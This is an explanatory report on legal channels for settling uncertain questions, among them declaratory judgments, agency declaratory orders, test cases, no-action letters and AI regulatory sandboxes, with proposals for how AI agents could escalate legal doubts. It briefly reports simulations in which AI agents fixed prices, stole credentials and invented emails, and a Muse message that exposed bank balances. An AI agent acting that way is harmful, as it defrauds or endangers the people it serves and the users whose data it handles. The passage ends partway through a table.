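In *Aetna Life Insurance Co. v. Haworth* (1937), the Supreme Court reversed two lower courts that had dismissed the insurer's suit because they saw no controversy. It held that a dispute must be definite and concrete, between parties with opposing legal interests, and that a judge must be able to settle it conclusively instead of giving "an opinion advising what the law would be upon a hypothetical state of facts". Haworth's lawyers objected that his health might change. The Court replied that his condition when he stopped paying was a definite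 fact, and that it made no difference that the insurer had sued first.

The import agent's original question would have failed this test. Customs had taken no position on the lamp when the compliance manager first read the agent's request, so the importer had doubts about the law but no opposing party. An unsettled legal question isn't a controversy until someone asserts a claim, even if the arguments are evenly balanced.

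### Suing without breaking the contract first

MedImmune made Synagis, a drug that prevents respiratory disease in infants and young children, and had a patent licence from Genentech. In December 2001, Genentech obtained a new patent. It then told MedImmune that the patent covered Synagis and that it expected royalties from March 2002. MedImmune believed that the patent was invalid and that Synagis did not infringe it. But if MedImmune refused to pay and lost the resulting lawsuit, a court could triple the damages and ban sales of Synagis, which brought in more than 80 per cent of the company's sales revenue. MedImmune paid under protest and sued for a declaration that it owed nothing.

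The lower courts dismissed that claim because their rule required a company to have a reasonable apprehension that the patent owner would sue it, and a licensee that keeps paying has none. In *MedImmune, Inc. v. Genentech, Inc.* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected the rule by eight votes to one. The test is whether the facts, "under all the circumstances", show a substantial controversy between parties with adverse legal interests that is immediate and real enough to justify a declaration. MedImmune met this test even though its payments had removed the threat of a suit, because it had paid only under that threat.

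The Court had already let people challenge a law without first breaking it, as when a man wanted to distribute handbills at a shopping centre and feared prosecution. It saw no reason to treat a threat from a private party differently. Justice Scalia also discussed a 1928 case in which a tenant wanted to know whether its lease allowed it to demolish an old auditorium. The Court had declined to decide that question, but Scalia was confident that the result would be different under the 1934 Act if the two sides had disagreed as actively as MedImmune and Genentech did. He wrote that the Constitution does not require anyone to knock down a building or "bet the farm" before finding out their rights.

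Justice Thomas dissented. He argued that MedImmune wanted an advance ruling on a defence it might never need, and that a licensee paying under a contract it chose to sign is not in the position of someone threatened with prosecution.

Nearly five years after Genentech's royalties fell due, the courts had decided only that MedImmune could bring its claim, and had yet to decide whether it owed the money.

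The decision also affects what an AI agent should write on its principal's behalf. A firm demand for payment helps create a controversy, and the recipient can then sue first, in a court of its choosing. The agent should therefore get approval before sending such a demand, even though sending an email seems minor.

### When a court can still refuse

Judges also ask whether a dispute is ripe, which depends on whether it is fit for a decision now and how much hardship a delay would cause. In *MedImmune*, ripeness involved the same question as the threat of injury. Ripeness is a bigger obstacle when the opponent is a government agency that has not reached a final decision.

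*Bypassing Agency Adjudication* (2026) explains that a party may seek a declaration against an agency's unfinished action if the action violates a statute or the Constitution. But courts now apply several timing doctrines that can force the party to go through the agency's own procedure first. The article argues that judges should return to an older test, which asks whether the action is clearly unlawful and whether the agency's procedure offers an adequate remedy. That would help some companies but not the importer, because if both tariff headings are plausible, customs does not act clearly unlawfully by choosing either.

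A court can refuse to give a declaration even when a dispute is ripe, because the Act provides only that it "may" give one. In a 1952 case, a company that carried film within Utah asked for a declaration that this was interstate business, which would have limited the state regulator's power over it. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a declaration was inappropriate and that the Act gives courts discretion rather than giving litigants an absolute right. Federal judges also often decline to give a declaration when a state court is already hearing the same dispute.

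The Act excludes most federal tax questions. Its text, reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Declaratory Judgments (Sections 2201, 2202)*, makes a few exceptions, such as disputes over whether an organisation qualifies as a tax-exempt charity. Congress added the exclusion in 1935 to keep lawsuits from delaying tax collection. So if the IRS declines to issue a private letter ruling, the taxpayer usually cannot ask a court instead. The taxpayer has to file a return and then either contest the IRS's bill in the Tax Court or pay the tax and sue for a refund.

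### Courts that give advice

Federal judges have refused to give legal advice since 1793, when President Washington's government sent the Supreme Court's justices a list of questions about its obligations during a war between Britain and France. The justices answered that the Constitution kept the branches separate and that they should not advise the president outside a lawsuit. The refusal also has a practical benefit, because each side in a lawsuit has a reason to expose the weak points in the other's facts and arguments. A judge who answers a one-sided request has to find those weak points alone.

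Since 1780, the Massachusetts constitution has let the governor and the legislature ask the justices of the state's highest court for opinions on important legal questions. Several other American states have similar provisions. A legislature might ask whether a bill is constitutional before voting on it. In most of these states, the answer does not bind a court that later hears a real case.

In Canada, the federal cabinet can refer a question to the Supreme Court, and provincial governments can refer questions to their own highest courts. In a 1998 reference on whether Quebec could leave Canada unilaterally, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that courts should not give advisory opinions, reasoning that Canada's constitution does not separate the branches of government as strictly as the American one. Governments treat these opinions as binding in practice. The Court can decline to answer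 a question, as it did with one of the four in a 2004 reference on same-sex marriage.

A business can make little direct use of these procedures, because only public authorities can start them. An importer in Massachusetts or Ontario could at most lobby its government to use one. Preliminary references and certified questions are no easier to start, since both require a pending lawsuit.

### Declaratory orders from agencies

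US agencies can issue declaratory orders, which resemble courts' declaratory judgments but come with fewer restrictions. Section 554(e) of title 5 of the US Code, enacted in 1946, says an agency may issue one "to terminate a controversy or remove uncertainty". The constitutional rule that limits federal courts to actual disputes does not apply to agencies, so an applicant with an honest doubt and no opponent can qualify.

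ACUS's *Declaratory Orders* (2015) explains how declaratory orders work. A company usually petitions for one, but the agency can also issue one on its own initiative or at a court's request. The order imposes no penalty. It binds the agency and the named party on the facts assumed in the order, and is only guidance for everyone else. The agency may refuse to issue an order, and may change its position in a later proceeding if it explains why. A court can review both the order and a refusal.

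ACUS recommended that agencies use these orders more often. It argued that informal guidance leaves a company exposed if the agency changes its mind after the deal is done, and that when the stakes are high, even a small chance of this can be intolerable. It also advised agencies to:

- publish written procedures and explain what a petition should contain
- let other interested parties comment
- respond within a reasonable time, with brief reasons for any refusal
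- post all their orders in one place online.

Agencies had made little use of the power. According to The Regulatory Review's *Increasing Agency Use of Declaratory Orders* (2015), only five had formal procedures for such orders, and only two, the federal energy and communications regulators, issued them regularly. Federal News Network's *Emily Bremer*, an interview with the law professor who wrote the study behind the ACUS recommendation, attributes this reluctance to the orders' apparent finality and agencies' fear of judicial review. But finality and access to judicial review also make an order more valuable to the applicant than a no-action letter.

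A declaratory order now gives less protection against private lawsuits than it once did. American law lets people sue over unsolicited fax advertisements, and McLaughlin, a chiropractic practice, sued the drug distributor McKesson on behalf of many recipients. While the case was pending, another company petitioned the Federal Communications Commission, which declared that the law did not cover faxes received through an online service. The trial court and the appeals court treated the declaration as binding, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Leveling—or Blowing Up—the Hobbs Act Playing Field?* (2025) recounts.

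In June 2025, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that trial courts do not have to accept the agency's reading. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court's FCC Decision a 'Game Changer' for Challengers* describes the ruling as building on *Loper Bright*. McKesson could still argue that the commission was right, but it had to persuade the judge. An agent should therefore disregard ACUS's 2015 remark that courts typically defer to these orders.

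### The English test case on pandemic insurance

English courts can issue declarations too, and the Financial Markets Test Case Scheme lets them settle a question for a whole market. The scheme covers issues of general importance to financial markets on which people need authoritative guidance quickly. The parties must have opposing interests in the answer, but neither needs a legal claim against the other. The court must also be satisfied that somebody will properly argue each side.

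The scheme's first case arose from the pandemic. When the British government closed businesses in March 2020, many of them claimed on their business interruption insurance. These policies usually required physical damage, such as a fire, but some also covered interruptions caused by infectious disease or official orders. Many insurers refused to pay.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates insurers' conduct, agreed with eight insurers to bring a test case. The FCA drafted the questions, chose the sample policies and published its drafts for comment. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2021) puts the sample at 28 clauses in 21 policies. The FCA argued the policyholders' side, and two groups of policyholders joined the case to add their own arguments.

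The parties agreed on a chronology of the outbreak and the government's measures. They also asked the court to assume facts about typical businesses, such as those that had to close and those that could stay open, so nobody had to prove how much any particular business had lost.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 June 2020 | The FCA starts the case |
| July 2020 | Two High Court judges hold the trial remotely |
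| 15 September 2020 | The High Court gives judgment, largely for the FCA |
| 16–19 November 2020 | The Supreme Court hears the appeals, which skip the Court of Appeal |
| 15 January 2021 | The Supreme Court gives judgment |

In *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), the Supreme Court dismissed the insurers' appeals and allowed all four of the FCA's, two of them with qualifications. The case took just over seven months, including the appeal.

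One of the main issues was causation. Some policies covered losses from a disease that occurred within a set distance of the business, often 25 miles. The insurers argued that the government would have imposed the same lockdown even if nobody within that distance had fallen ill, so the local cases had not caused the loss. The Court held that the government had responded to all the cases in the country together, and that each was an equally effective cause of the lockdown. A single case within the distance was therefore enough for the policy to cover the loss.

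The judgment bound only the FCA and the eight insurers. But lower courts have to follow the Supreme Court's reasoning, and Lloyd's Law Reporter's *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and Others* (2021) estimates that the judgment affected some 700 policies from more than 60 insurers and up to 370,000 policyholders. Those policyholders got a favourable precedent without having to sue, but they had little control over how the FCA argued their side. The law firm Hausfeld, in *The FCA test case and collective justice*, wants such cases to leave more room for individual voices.

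After the case, each policyholder still had to show how much it had lost, and policy wordings outside the sample needed further lawsuits. The Court of Appeal did not decide until 2024 whether the same reasoning applied to policies that covered disease only at the insured premises.

A US federal court probably could not have heard the FCA's case in this form. Unlike Aetna, the FCA was not a party to any of the policies, and much of the argument rested on assumed facts. The English approach works if the assumed facts match those of real businesses and if both sides have good lawyers and a reason to win. An AI agent could help with the first condition by reporting which assumed facts match its principal's situation.

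### Which of an agent's questions suit a court

Suppose a company licenses accounting software at a price per "user". The company has 1,000 AI agents that log in, and the supplier counts each agent as a user and demands an extra $2 million a year. The company disagrees but needs to keep its access. It could pay under protest and sue for a declaration, as MedImmune did.

This question is a good one for a court because two opponents have taken definite positions on it and it will recur every year until the licence ends. The amount at stake is probably several times the legal fees. The facts are also stable, because the answer depends mainly on the wording of a contract that neither side can change alone. If the answer depended on how much the agents did without human approval, a software update could make the declaration useless before the court issued it.

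The first consignment of sensor lamps is a poor candidate on every count. In the United States, disputes over tariff headings go to a specialised court, the Court of International Trade. An importer can challenge a customs ruling there before the goods arrive, but only if it shows that waiting would cause it irreparable harm. The lamps are already at the port, and a $12,000 overpayment that the importer can recover is not irreparable. Importers usually reach the court by suing for a refund after customs has rejected a protest. This importer has also obtained a ruling in its favour, so it no longer has an opponent.

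If customs had chosen the lamp heading, the importer would have had a real dispute but no good reason to sue. Suppose the lawsuit would cost $100,000 and the importer had a 60 per cent chance of winning. Each consignment would add $7,200 to the expected gain (60 per cent of $12,000), so the importer would need 14 consignments to cover its costs, and it expects only five. It would also have to wait for a decision. Mead's dispute with customs over its day planners lasted from 1993 to 2002, and after nine years a lamp with a 2026 sensor would be long out of production.

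Even a win might not settle the matter for good, because the Supreme Court held in 1927 that a judgment on the classification of one import does not stop the government from contesting the classification of the next, though the earlier decision still counts as precedent. A lawsuit might be worthwhile for a group of importers who sell nearly identical lamps and could share the cost. The agent can help its principal judge whether it is worthwhile by counting how many past and planned shipments depend on the classification, and by asking the importers' trade association whether other members have the same problem.

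## Advice and supervised trials that regulators offer for AI products

A court's declaration is most useful when the facts stay the same, but developers often retrain AI models, connect them to new tools and let them act with less supervision. Some regulators therefore advise companies on AI products during development, or supervise trials with real customers. Most applicants are companies that build or sell AI products, whereas the importer only uses one.

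### A lending model that outgrew its letter

The US lending platform Upstart uses machine learning to estimate whether applicants will repay a loan and what interest rate they should pay. Besides income and credit history, its model used education and employment, which raised doubts about whether it could discriminate unlawfully. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and certain other traits. At the time, regulators read it as also covering neutral criteria that put one group at an unjustified disadvantage. If a model favours graduates of certain colleges, and few Black students attend those colleges, the lender might break the law even if the model has no data on applicants' race.

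In September 2017, staff at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gave the lender Upstart the agency's first no-action letter. It said the staff had no present intention of recommending enforcement action under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act over Upstart's automated model for underwriting loans. The letter lasted three years. In return, Upstart had to test the model for unequal results, compare it with a conventional one, and report to the bureau.

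The bureau published some results in 2019. Upstart's model approved 27 per cent more applicants than the conventional model, at interest rates 16 per cent lower on average. Approvals rose by 23 to 29 per cent in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested. The comparison showed no disparities that required further analysis under the testing plan. But Upstart ran these simulations itself, and the bureau did not repeat them.

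In 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, requested quotes from Upstart for imaginary applicants who differed only in their college. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid about $3,500 more on a five-year loan of $30,000 than a graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the method but agreed to let a civil rights law firm examine its model. The firm found lower approval rates for Black applicants and looked for a version of the model that would narrow the gap. Its final report in 2024 left open how much accuracy a lender must give up for a less discriminatory model, so that question was still unresolved after the no-action letter had let Upstart operate for years.

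The bureau issued a second letter in November 2020, also for three years. It required Upstart to follow a testing plan and to notify the bureau of significant changes to the model. In April 2022, Upstart told the bureau it wanted to add many new variables. The bureau needed time to review them, and Upstart did not want to wait, so it asked to give up the letter, which the bureau ended that June. Upstart still had to obey the Act, but it could now update its model whenever it liked, which it evidently valued more than the promise.

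The bureau abandoned its no-action programme in September 2022, saying the programme had not achieved its aims. It announced a new policy with stricter terms in January 2025. Four months later, under new leadership, it withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. A lender that wants a letter now should therefore first ask whether the bureau will consider an application.

### An unfavourable answer in Japan

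Since 2014, Japan's "system for clarifying grey areas" has let companies ask whether a planned business falls under an existing regulation. The company describes its plan to the ministry responsible for its industry, which passes the question to the ministry that administers that regulation. The answer normally arrives within a month, and the government publishes it.

In 2022, a company used it to ask about software that would use AI to review contracts and flag clauses that were legally risky for the customer. Article 72 of Japan's Attorney Act bars non-lawyers from handling certain legal matters for payment. The Justice Ministry replied in June that it could not rule out a violation, and it gave similar answers to other companies that October.

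These answers were awkward for companies that already sold such software, because the ministry had neither permitted it nor said which features were the problem. The government's council on regulatory reform took up the matter, and in August 2023 the ministry published general guidelines. They explain that a service violates Article 72 only if all of these are true:

- The provider offers it for payment, which can include indirect payment.
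- It concerns a legal dispute. A routine contract between companies that have no quarrel usually does not, but a settlement of an existing dispute does.
- It performs legal work, such as giving an opinion on how the law applies to the customer's own case. Software that only compares the wording of a contract with a template does not.

Even a service that meets all three conditions is acceptable if a lawyer uses it and checks the output personally. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but developers can check each feature against them and remove the risky ones. The published answers were unfavourable, but they also helped by giving officials and the industry real products to argue about.

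### A promise to everyone who meets the conditions

American developers of legal software face legal uncertainty in all 50 states, because every state restricts who may practise law and there is no agreed definition of practising law. In *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies*, Bednarz, Byram and colleagues (2026) offer state regulators a toolkit for addressing this uncertainty, based on discussions with more than 250 people. They argue that fear of prosecution keeps useful tools from people who cannot afford a lawyer. More than three quarters of civil cases in state courts involve at least one party without a lawyer.

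A regulator could answer with no-action letters, but it would have to examine each tool separately. The toolkit's main proposal is a non-prosecution policy, in which the regulator announces that it will ordinarily not pursue anyone who meets published conditions. Nobody has to apply. Colorado adopted the first such policy in September 2025, after a committee had met about once a month for a year and a half. Its conditions for software providers who are not lawyers include these:

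- A lawyer must supervise the work or serve as compliance officer.
- The provider must tell users that they are not getting a lawyer's services, explain what happens to their information, and obtain their consent.
- It may not promise results or claim that its service equals a lawyer's.
- It may not cover cases that could lead to imprisonment or juvenile detention, or that may involve a child's safety or the loss of parental rights.

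Some members of the Colorado committee opposed excluding certain subjects, because people in those cases also go without help. Participants in later workshops objected to the lawyer requirement because it raises costs and could protect lawyers from competition, just like the rules the policy was meant to soften. Bednarz and colleagues point out that a lawyer who supervises such a tool might be breaking professional ethics rules, since the policy leaves the underlying law unchanged.

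Like a no-action letter, the policy is no defence if a customer sues, and a later regulator can withdraw it. A neighbouring state can still prosecute a provider that offers the same software there. In most states, unauthorised practice is both a civil and a criminal offence, so a policy gives real protection only if both enforcement authorities support it. Bednarz and colleagues admit that 50 separate policies could create a new patchwork, and they describe their proposal as a temporary measure until the rules change.

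The toolkit favours policies that treat software built for legal problems differently from general-purpose AI, which more often gives confident wrong answers. This distinction may be sensible for chatbots, but it is harder to apply to AI agents. A general-purpose agent that a tenant uses to manage her household may find an eviction notice in her inbox. If the agent explained the notice to her, a policy limited to specialised tools would not protect the agent's provider.

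A non-prosecution policy also produces little information about how the software affects its users. Colorado does not admit providers individually or require them to report results. Bednarz and colleagues acknowledge that evidence on consumer outcomes is still limited and recommend that states also consider sandboxes, because these require participants to report data.

### Sandboxes in Europe, Utah and Texas

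Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, alone or with other states. In a sandbox, a company develops and tests its system for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authority. The authority gives guidance, looks for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and can stop the trial if there is no effective way to reduce a serious risk. At the end, the authority writes a report that the company can use as evidence that the system complies with the Act.

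A sandbox protects a company from some fines during the trial, but anyone the system harms can still claim damages. If the company keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, it cannot be fined for breaking the AI Act. It is safe from fines under another law, such as data protection law, only if the authority for that law also helped supervise the trial and gave guidance. A bank that tests a lending model with the AI authority alone could therefore still be fined under data protection law.

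Member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to open the sandboxes. The EU Council formally approved a revised timetable for the Act in mid-2026, as Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026) reports, and they now have until 2 August 2027. Spain began early, choosing 12 high-risk systems for a pilot in 2025, and later published guides to the Act that drew on the pilot.

Two American states have schemes of their own:

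| | EU AI Act | Utah | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Sandboxes due by August 2027 | Since May 2024 | Since January 2026 |
| Relief | No fines under the Act for following the plan and guidance in good faith | Negotiated, such as time to correct a breach or a lower fine | No state penalties under the rules waived for the trial |
| Length | Set in the plan | Up to 12 months, with one possible extension | Up to 36 months |
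| What still applies | Claims for damages, and laws whose authorities did not take part | Every rule the agreement does not relax | The AI statute's own prohibitions, and all rules the state has not waived |

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had announced only a handful of agreements by early 2026. The first was with ElizaChat, which was developing a mental-health chatbot for teenagers. The office was also studying mental-health chatbots more widely, and in 2025 the state passed a law that restricts advertising in them and bars companies from selling users' health information. The law is the clearest result so far, though the study contributed to it at least as much as any trial did.

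In a later agreement, Utah allowed the company Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could issue them alone, and the system refers uncertain cases to a doctor. This arrangement tests whether the AI's decisions match a doctor's and whether it identifies the cases it should not decide.

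The Texas scheme is too new to have much of a record. A company that entered on the scheme's first day could keep testing until the end of 2028. Participants must report to the state every quarter, so Texas should eventually learn more than Colorado does about how the products perform.

### The UK's joint answers, and a pizza order

A company with a new AI product may have to satisfy several regulators, and it may get conflicting answers if it asks them separately. In the UK, four regulators cooperate in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the FCA, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the communications regulator Ofcom, and the data protection regulator (ICO). In April 2024, they opened the AI and Digital Hub, a one-year pilot. A company could submit a question that concerned at least two of the four and receive a free joint answer. The advice was informal and did not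 bind the regulators. They published case studies so that others could use the answers.

After the pilot, the DRCF published lessons for innovators and launched a Thematic Innovation Hub, which covers one subject at a time, starting with AI agents. The hub gathers views from many organisations, which is useful for writing guidance but doesn't give a company an answer to its own question. Participants told the DRCF that privacy rules took a long time to work through, and that small firms, start-ups and sole traders especially needed guidance. The forum has also received £800,000 to build a single online library of digital regulation, according to DRCF's *News & Events*.

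The FCA also offers supervised testing. Its Supercharged Sandbox is for firms that are still experimenting, and AI Live Testing is for those ready to deploy. In November 2026, an AI agent in the sandbox bought pizzas from Papa John's and paid from a customer's bank account without a card. TrueLayer, the payment company involved, says this was the UK's first cardless payment by an AI agent, according to Tech.eu's *Papa John’s pizza order first UK cardless payment by AI agent* (2026).

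The trial was about limits on the agent's authority. The customer sets spending limits with the bank once, and the bank then declines any payment that exceeds them, according to The Paypers' *Papa John's, TrueLayer test AI-led Pay by Bank*. The agent never receives a password, and the customer can cancel at any time. Because the bank enforces the limits, they hold even if the agent misunderstands its instructions, though the agent could still order the wrong item within them.

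### Muse arrives before the answers

On 24 November 2026, Meta launched its personal agent Muse in the UK. Users can connect it to their email, calendars and shopping accounts, and Meta says Muse asks for approval before completing a purchase. CNA's *AI agents could trigger financial regulation for tech firms, UK watchdog says* reports that Muse had already been downloaded more than 10 million times since its American launch in September.

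British regulators had been preparing for such products. According to Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), the DRCF's March paper on agents described simulations in which systems fixed prices, stole credentials and invented emails. On 30 October, the four regulators jointly stated that existing law applies to personal agents and that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the deploying organisation's responsibility.

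They followed this with a letter to ministers on 16 November. According to the summary in The Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026), the regulators expect companies to approach them early, find out which requirements apply, comply before launch, and check later changes to the product against those requirements. The regulators also want to hear early from businesses that plan to work with an agent's provider, such as banks and phone companies.

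The FCA issued its own statement on the day Muse arrived, without naming Meta. It warned that calling a business a technology provider does not exempt it from financial regulation. Whether the rules apply depends on what the agent does. The Paypers lists payment services, credit broking and financial advice among the activities that may require authorisation, and notes that a product that changes after launch can come within the rules. For example, a budgeting assistant that starts recommending loans may become a credit broker. The FCA offered help with testing through its AI Lab and announced a policy workshop on agents.

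Meta had talked to the regulators before launch, and two of them obtained concessions. The CMA got Meta to change its UK terms, which now oblige it to use "reasonable skill and care" in providing Muse, according to Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper* (2026), which cites WIRED. The same terms state that Muse's output may be inaccurate and that Muse may not complete actions as intended. The ICO, the data protection regulator, announced in its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that Meta had agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, which lets the ICO examine the technology and users' feedback as the product develops.

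Neither step amounts to approval. The CMA's chief executive, quoted in LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant*, said that the terms were now fairer but that the authority still had to examine how Muse works in practice. Media Drum World relays a Reuters report that Meta's own staff had raised concerns, including about a case in which Muse sent a message containing random bank balances.

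The FCA suggested a joint test of Muse in its sandbox, but Meta declined. Realtid's *Meta sa nej till test av AI-agent*, a Swedish report of the same WIRED story, says the FCA wanted to see how the agent dealt with ordinary consumers and their payments. The FCA's head of innovation said such tests normally take weeks or months to prepare, and that Meta had told the FCA of its plans only the month before. Meta replied that it had engaged constructively with regulators. Taking part was voluntary, so refusing had no official consequences for Meta, and the FCA now has to watch the product in use instead.

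Some of the legal questions had no answer yet. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, ICO executive Malcolm (2026) acknowledged that consumer agents raise novel questions about how data protection law applies, such as how to handle permissions that change as the agent works. The ICO plans to publish guidance in spring 2027, months after Meta's launch. If Meta had waited, a less cautious competitor could have reached the market first.

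### Clearing a product is different from answering its questions

All these schemes examine a product or a planned service. The applicant describes what the software will do in general, and the regulator considers whether it may do that and under what safeguards. An agent's questions are about particular acts. For example, Meta says that Muse can renew car insurance. The form might ask whether the customer drives for business, and she might drive to a second office once a week. Her policy may not define "business" clearly enough to show whether that counts. Neither the CMA's work on Meta's terms nor a trial in the FCA's sandbox would answer that question. Muse would have to ask the customer, and she might have to ask the insurer.

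The two kinds of question also differ in who asks them and how urgent they are. A developer can plan for months of talks with a regulator before a launch. In the insurance example, the customer has the legal problem but no contact with the regulator, and the renewal may be due tonight. In the lamp example, even a thorough official test of the import agent would not show which tariff heading is right, so the importer would still need the customs ruling.

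A product trial can, however, test how the agent behaves when it meets such a question. Supervisors could give an import agent 100 declarations, ten of which involve headings that customs has never settled. They could then record how often it stops, whom it tells, and how many of the other 90 it delays unnecessarily. Doctronic's trial comes closest to this, because Utah approved a system that hands uncertain cases to doctors. The approval covers how the system hands cases over, and a doctor still decides each one.

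### Who gets help

Critics often say these schemes favour companies with the money and staff to take part. Applying means gathering documents, paying lawyers and sometimes sharing commercial plans. A company that is accepted can also present its participation as a kind of official approval.

Some of the evidence supports this. In its first three years, the CFPB's original programme produced one letter, for Upstart. According to the FCA's *UK Financial Conduct Authority Helps Firms To Test AI Safely*, the first group in its live testing had seven members, including NatWest, Santander, Monzo and Scottish Widows, which is part of Lloyds. But this scheme is for firms ready to deploy AI to financial customers, so one would expect it to include banks. The second group in the Supercharged Sandbox has 21 organisations, and the FCA announced that Anthropic would give participants access to its Claude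 models. That reduces one advantage of big firms, which can more easily pay for such models.

Demand is growing. The FCA (2026) reported 49 per cent more applications to its Regulatory Sandbox and Innovation Pathways than in the previous year. This increase does not show which firms were accepted or which never applied because of the cost.

The best evidence on benefits comes from the FCA's original sandbox for financial technology, which opened in 2016 and served many start-ups. Economists Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr and colleagues (2020) found that firms in the sandbox raised about 15 per cent more capital over the next two years than comparable firms outside it, and that their chance of raising any capital rose by about half. This suggests that a sandbox can help young companies that investors know little about, though not that customers were better off. The FCA also chose the entrants,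 so some of the difference may reflect the quality of the firms.

A scheme's rules affect who can use it. Small companies can use the EU's sandboxes for free, apart from exceptional costs, and those based in the EU have priority. The British hub was free for everyone. Colorado's policy and Japan's guidelines are easier still to use, because a two-person start-up can rely on them without writing to anyone, although in Colorado it would still have to pay for a lawyer. The criticism therefore applies most to individually negotiated relief, such as Upstart's letters and Utah's agreements. An obvious remedy is to publish the terms of that relief and offer them to anyone who meets the same conditions.

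Meta's refusal shows that money is not the only factor in who takes part. A large company can launch without a regulator's help and may see more risk than benefit in asking for it. In 2025, the ICO examined a system that Meta had designed to measure advertising without tracking people, and concluded that the system still required users' consent. Figueiredo (2025), in *Meta questions UK ICO’s stance after cookie-alternative analysis*, reports Meta's complaint that a sandbox should promote innovation as well as give compliance advice. Nothing links that dispute to Muse, but a voluntary scheme will have trouble attracting companies that expect an unwelcome answer, as Givati argued about tax rulings.

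Better data would help settle who benefits. In *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, UK ministers Kendall and Kyle have asked 19 regulators to publish plans for supporting safe AI and to report on their progress every year. Those reports could include how many companies of each size applied for help, how many were refused, and how long the rest waited for an answer.

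## Adapting these channels to questions raised by agents

Official channels for legal questions are designed for an applicant who has one question, can wait for the answer and will sign the request. AI agents often meet none of these conditions. The import agent can complete a declaration in seconds, but customs usually takes up to 30 days to rule and the IRS can take months. A company with 1,000 agents may have hundreds of questions a day.

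The facts also change quickly. The lamp's manufacturer can change how the sensor works with a software update, and the agent's supplier may replace the underlying AI model several times a year. Upstart gave up its no-action letter because the regulator could not review changes to its lending model fast enough.

The signature is the hardest requirement for an agent to meet. The IRS, for instance, requires a company officer to vouch for the facts. US customs lets an importer's "authorized agent" apply for a ruling, but its regulations define that agent as a person. No authority is known to accept a request that an AI agent files in its own name, though filing rules vary so widely that one may. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act does not define "agent", because legislators chose to regulate AI systems by what they do and not by how developers build them. An authority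 that wanted to accept requests from agents would have to write its own definition.

In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to become "consumers of law" that use contracts and courts to pursue their goals. In his example, a start-up's research agent buys market data and sues the seller when the data does not arrive. He acknowledges significant legal obstacles to this. In the meantime, requiring a person to sign each request slows the flow and makes someone answerable for the facts. The requirement stops working if a compliance officer has to sign 200 statements a day, since nobody can know the facts behind all of them.

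### A design with four levels

The following design is a proposal that combines existing parts. Nobody has tested the combination.

1. The agent looks for an earlier answer. Kolt and colleagues suggest legal knowledge bases for each jurisdiction, which an AI system could query as it works. They also describe research that uses collections of past decisions to guide later ones. The import agent's collection would hold published rulings, the importer's own rulings and the compliance manager's standing decisions.
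2. If no earlier answer applies, the agent asks the accountable person in the organisation, who can accept a risk or choose another plan.
3. The importer groups questions that raise the same legal doubt and puts that doubt to the regulator in one request.
4. The importer takes a question to court only if it has an opponent, the question keeps coming up, and the amount at stake exceeds the legal fees.

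Suppose the importer's agents handle 10,000 shipments a month and find a legal question in 600 of them. Earlier answers cover 540 of these. The other 60 go to the compliance manager, who settles 45 by declaring the heading with the higher duty, usually because the sums are small. The last 15 raise only three different questions, so the importer sends three requests to customs. It might go to court once every several years.

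Questions that raise the same legal issue cannot always be combined in one request. The sensor lamp, a mirror that measures humidity and a clock that measures noise all raise the question of whether a sensor turns a household article into an instrument, but US customs accepts at most five products in one classification request, and they must be of the same class or kind. The importer could ask about the lamp first and use customs' reasoning to predict how it would classify the mirror and the clock, although the ruling would not cover them. If many importers have the same doubt, a declaratory order or formal guidance would serve them better, since the agency could invite comments and settle the question for the whole group.

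While it waits, the agent should take whichever course the importer can reverse, as with the first consignment of lamps. Goods can then move before customs answers.

### A ruling that software can check

Customs authorities in the United States and the EU publish their rulings in searchable databases, but they write them for people. An agent has to work out from the prose which details mattered. An authority could attach a short record to each ruling that lists those details as conditions. The record for the sensor lamp might look like this:

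| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Issuer | US customs, with a digital signature that software can verify |
| Holder | The importer, whose compliance manager confirmed the facts |
| Jurisdiction | United States, all ports |
| Answer | Measuring instrument |
| Material facts | The sensor measures air. It sends readings to a phone. It works when the lamp is off. In other respects the goods match the description in the ruling letter. |
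| Product version | Lamp software 2.0 to 2.9 |
| AI model version | Not material to this answer |
| Law applied | The tariff schedule in force on the date of the ruling |
| Expiry | No fixed date, but the agent's copy lapses after seven days unless the agent renews it |
| Revocation | The address where customs posts changes, and the time of the last check |

The agent marks every condition as met, failed or unknown. The ruling covers the shipment if the record is still valid and all the conditions are met, but not if any condition has failed. If none has failed but at least one is unknown, the case is doubtful and the agent must ask.

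Customs should write the conditions itself, because deciding which facts matter is part of answering the legal question. If the importer's software extracted the conditions from the letter instead, a mistake could change the ruling's meaning. The letter should prevail wherever it differs from the conditions.

The seven-day limit addresses a problem that *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) discusses for agents' permissions. News of a revocation takes time to reach everyone who holds a copy. If each copy expires unless its holder renews it, no one can rely on a revoked permission for longer than the expiry period. The same holds for legal answers. US customs has to give notice before it reverses any ruling except the newest ones, so a weekly check is enough for most rulings. The agent should check the newest ones before each filing.

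### Three later shipments

The importer now receives three more consignments, each worth $240,000.

| Condition | Second consignment | Third consignment | Fourth consignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record valid, US import | Met | Met | Met |
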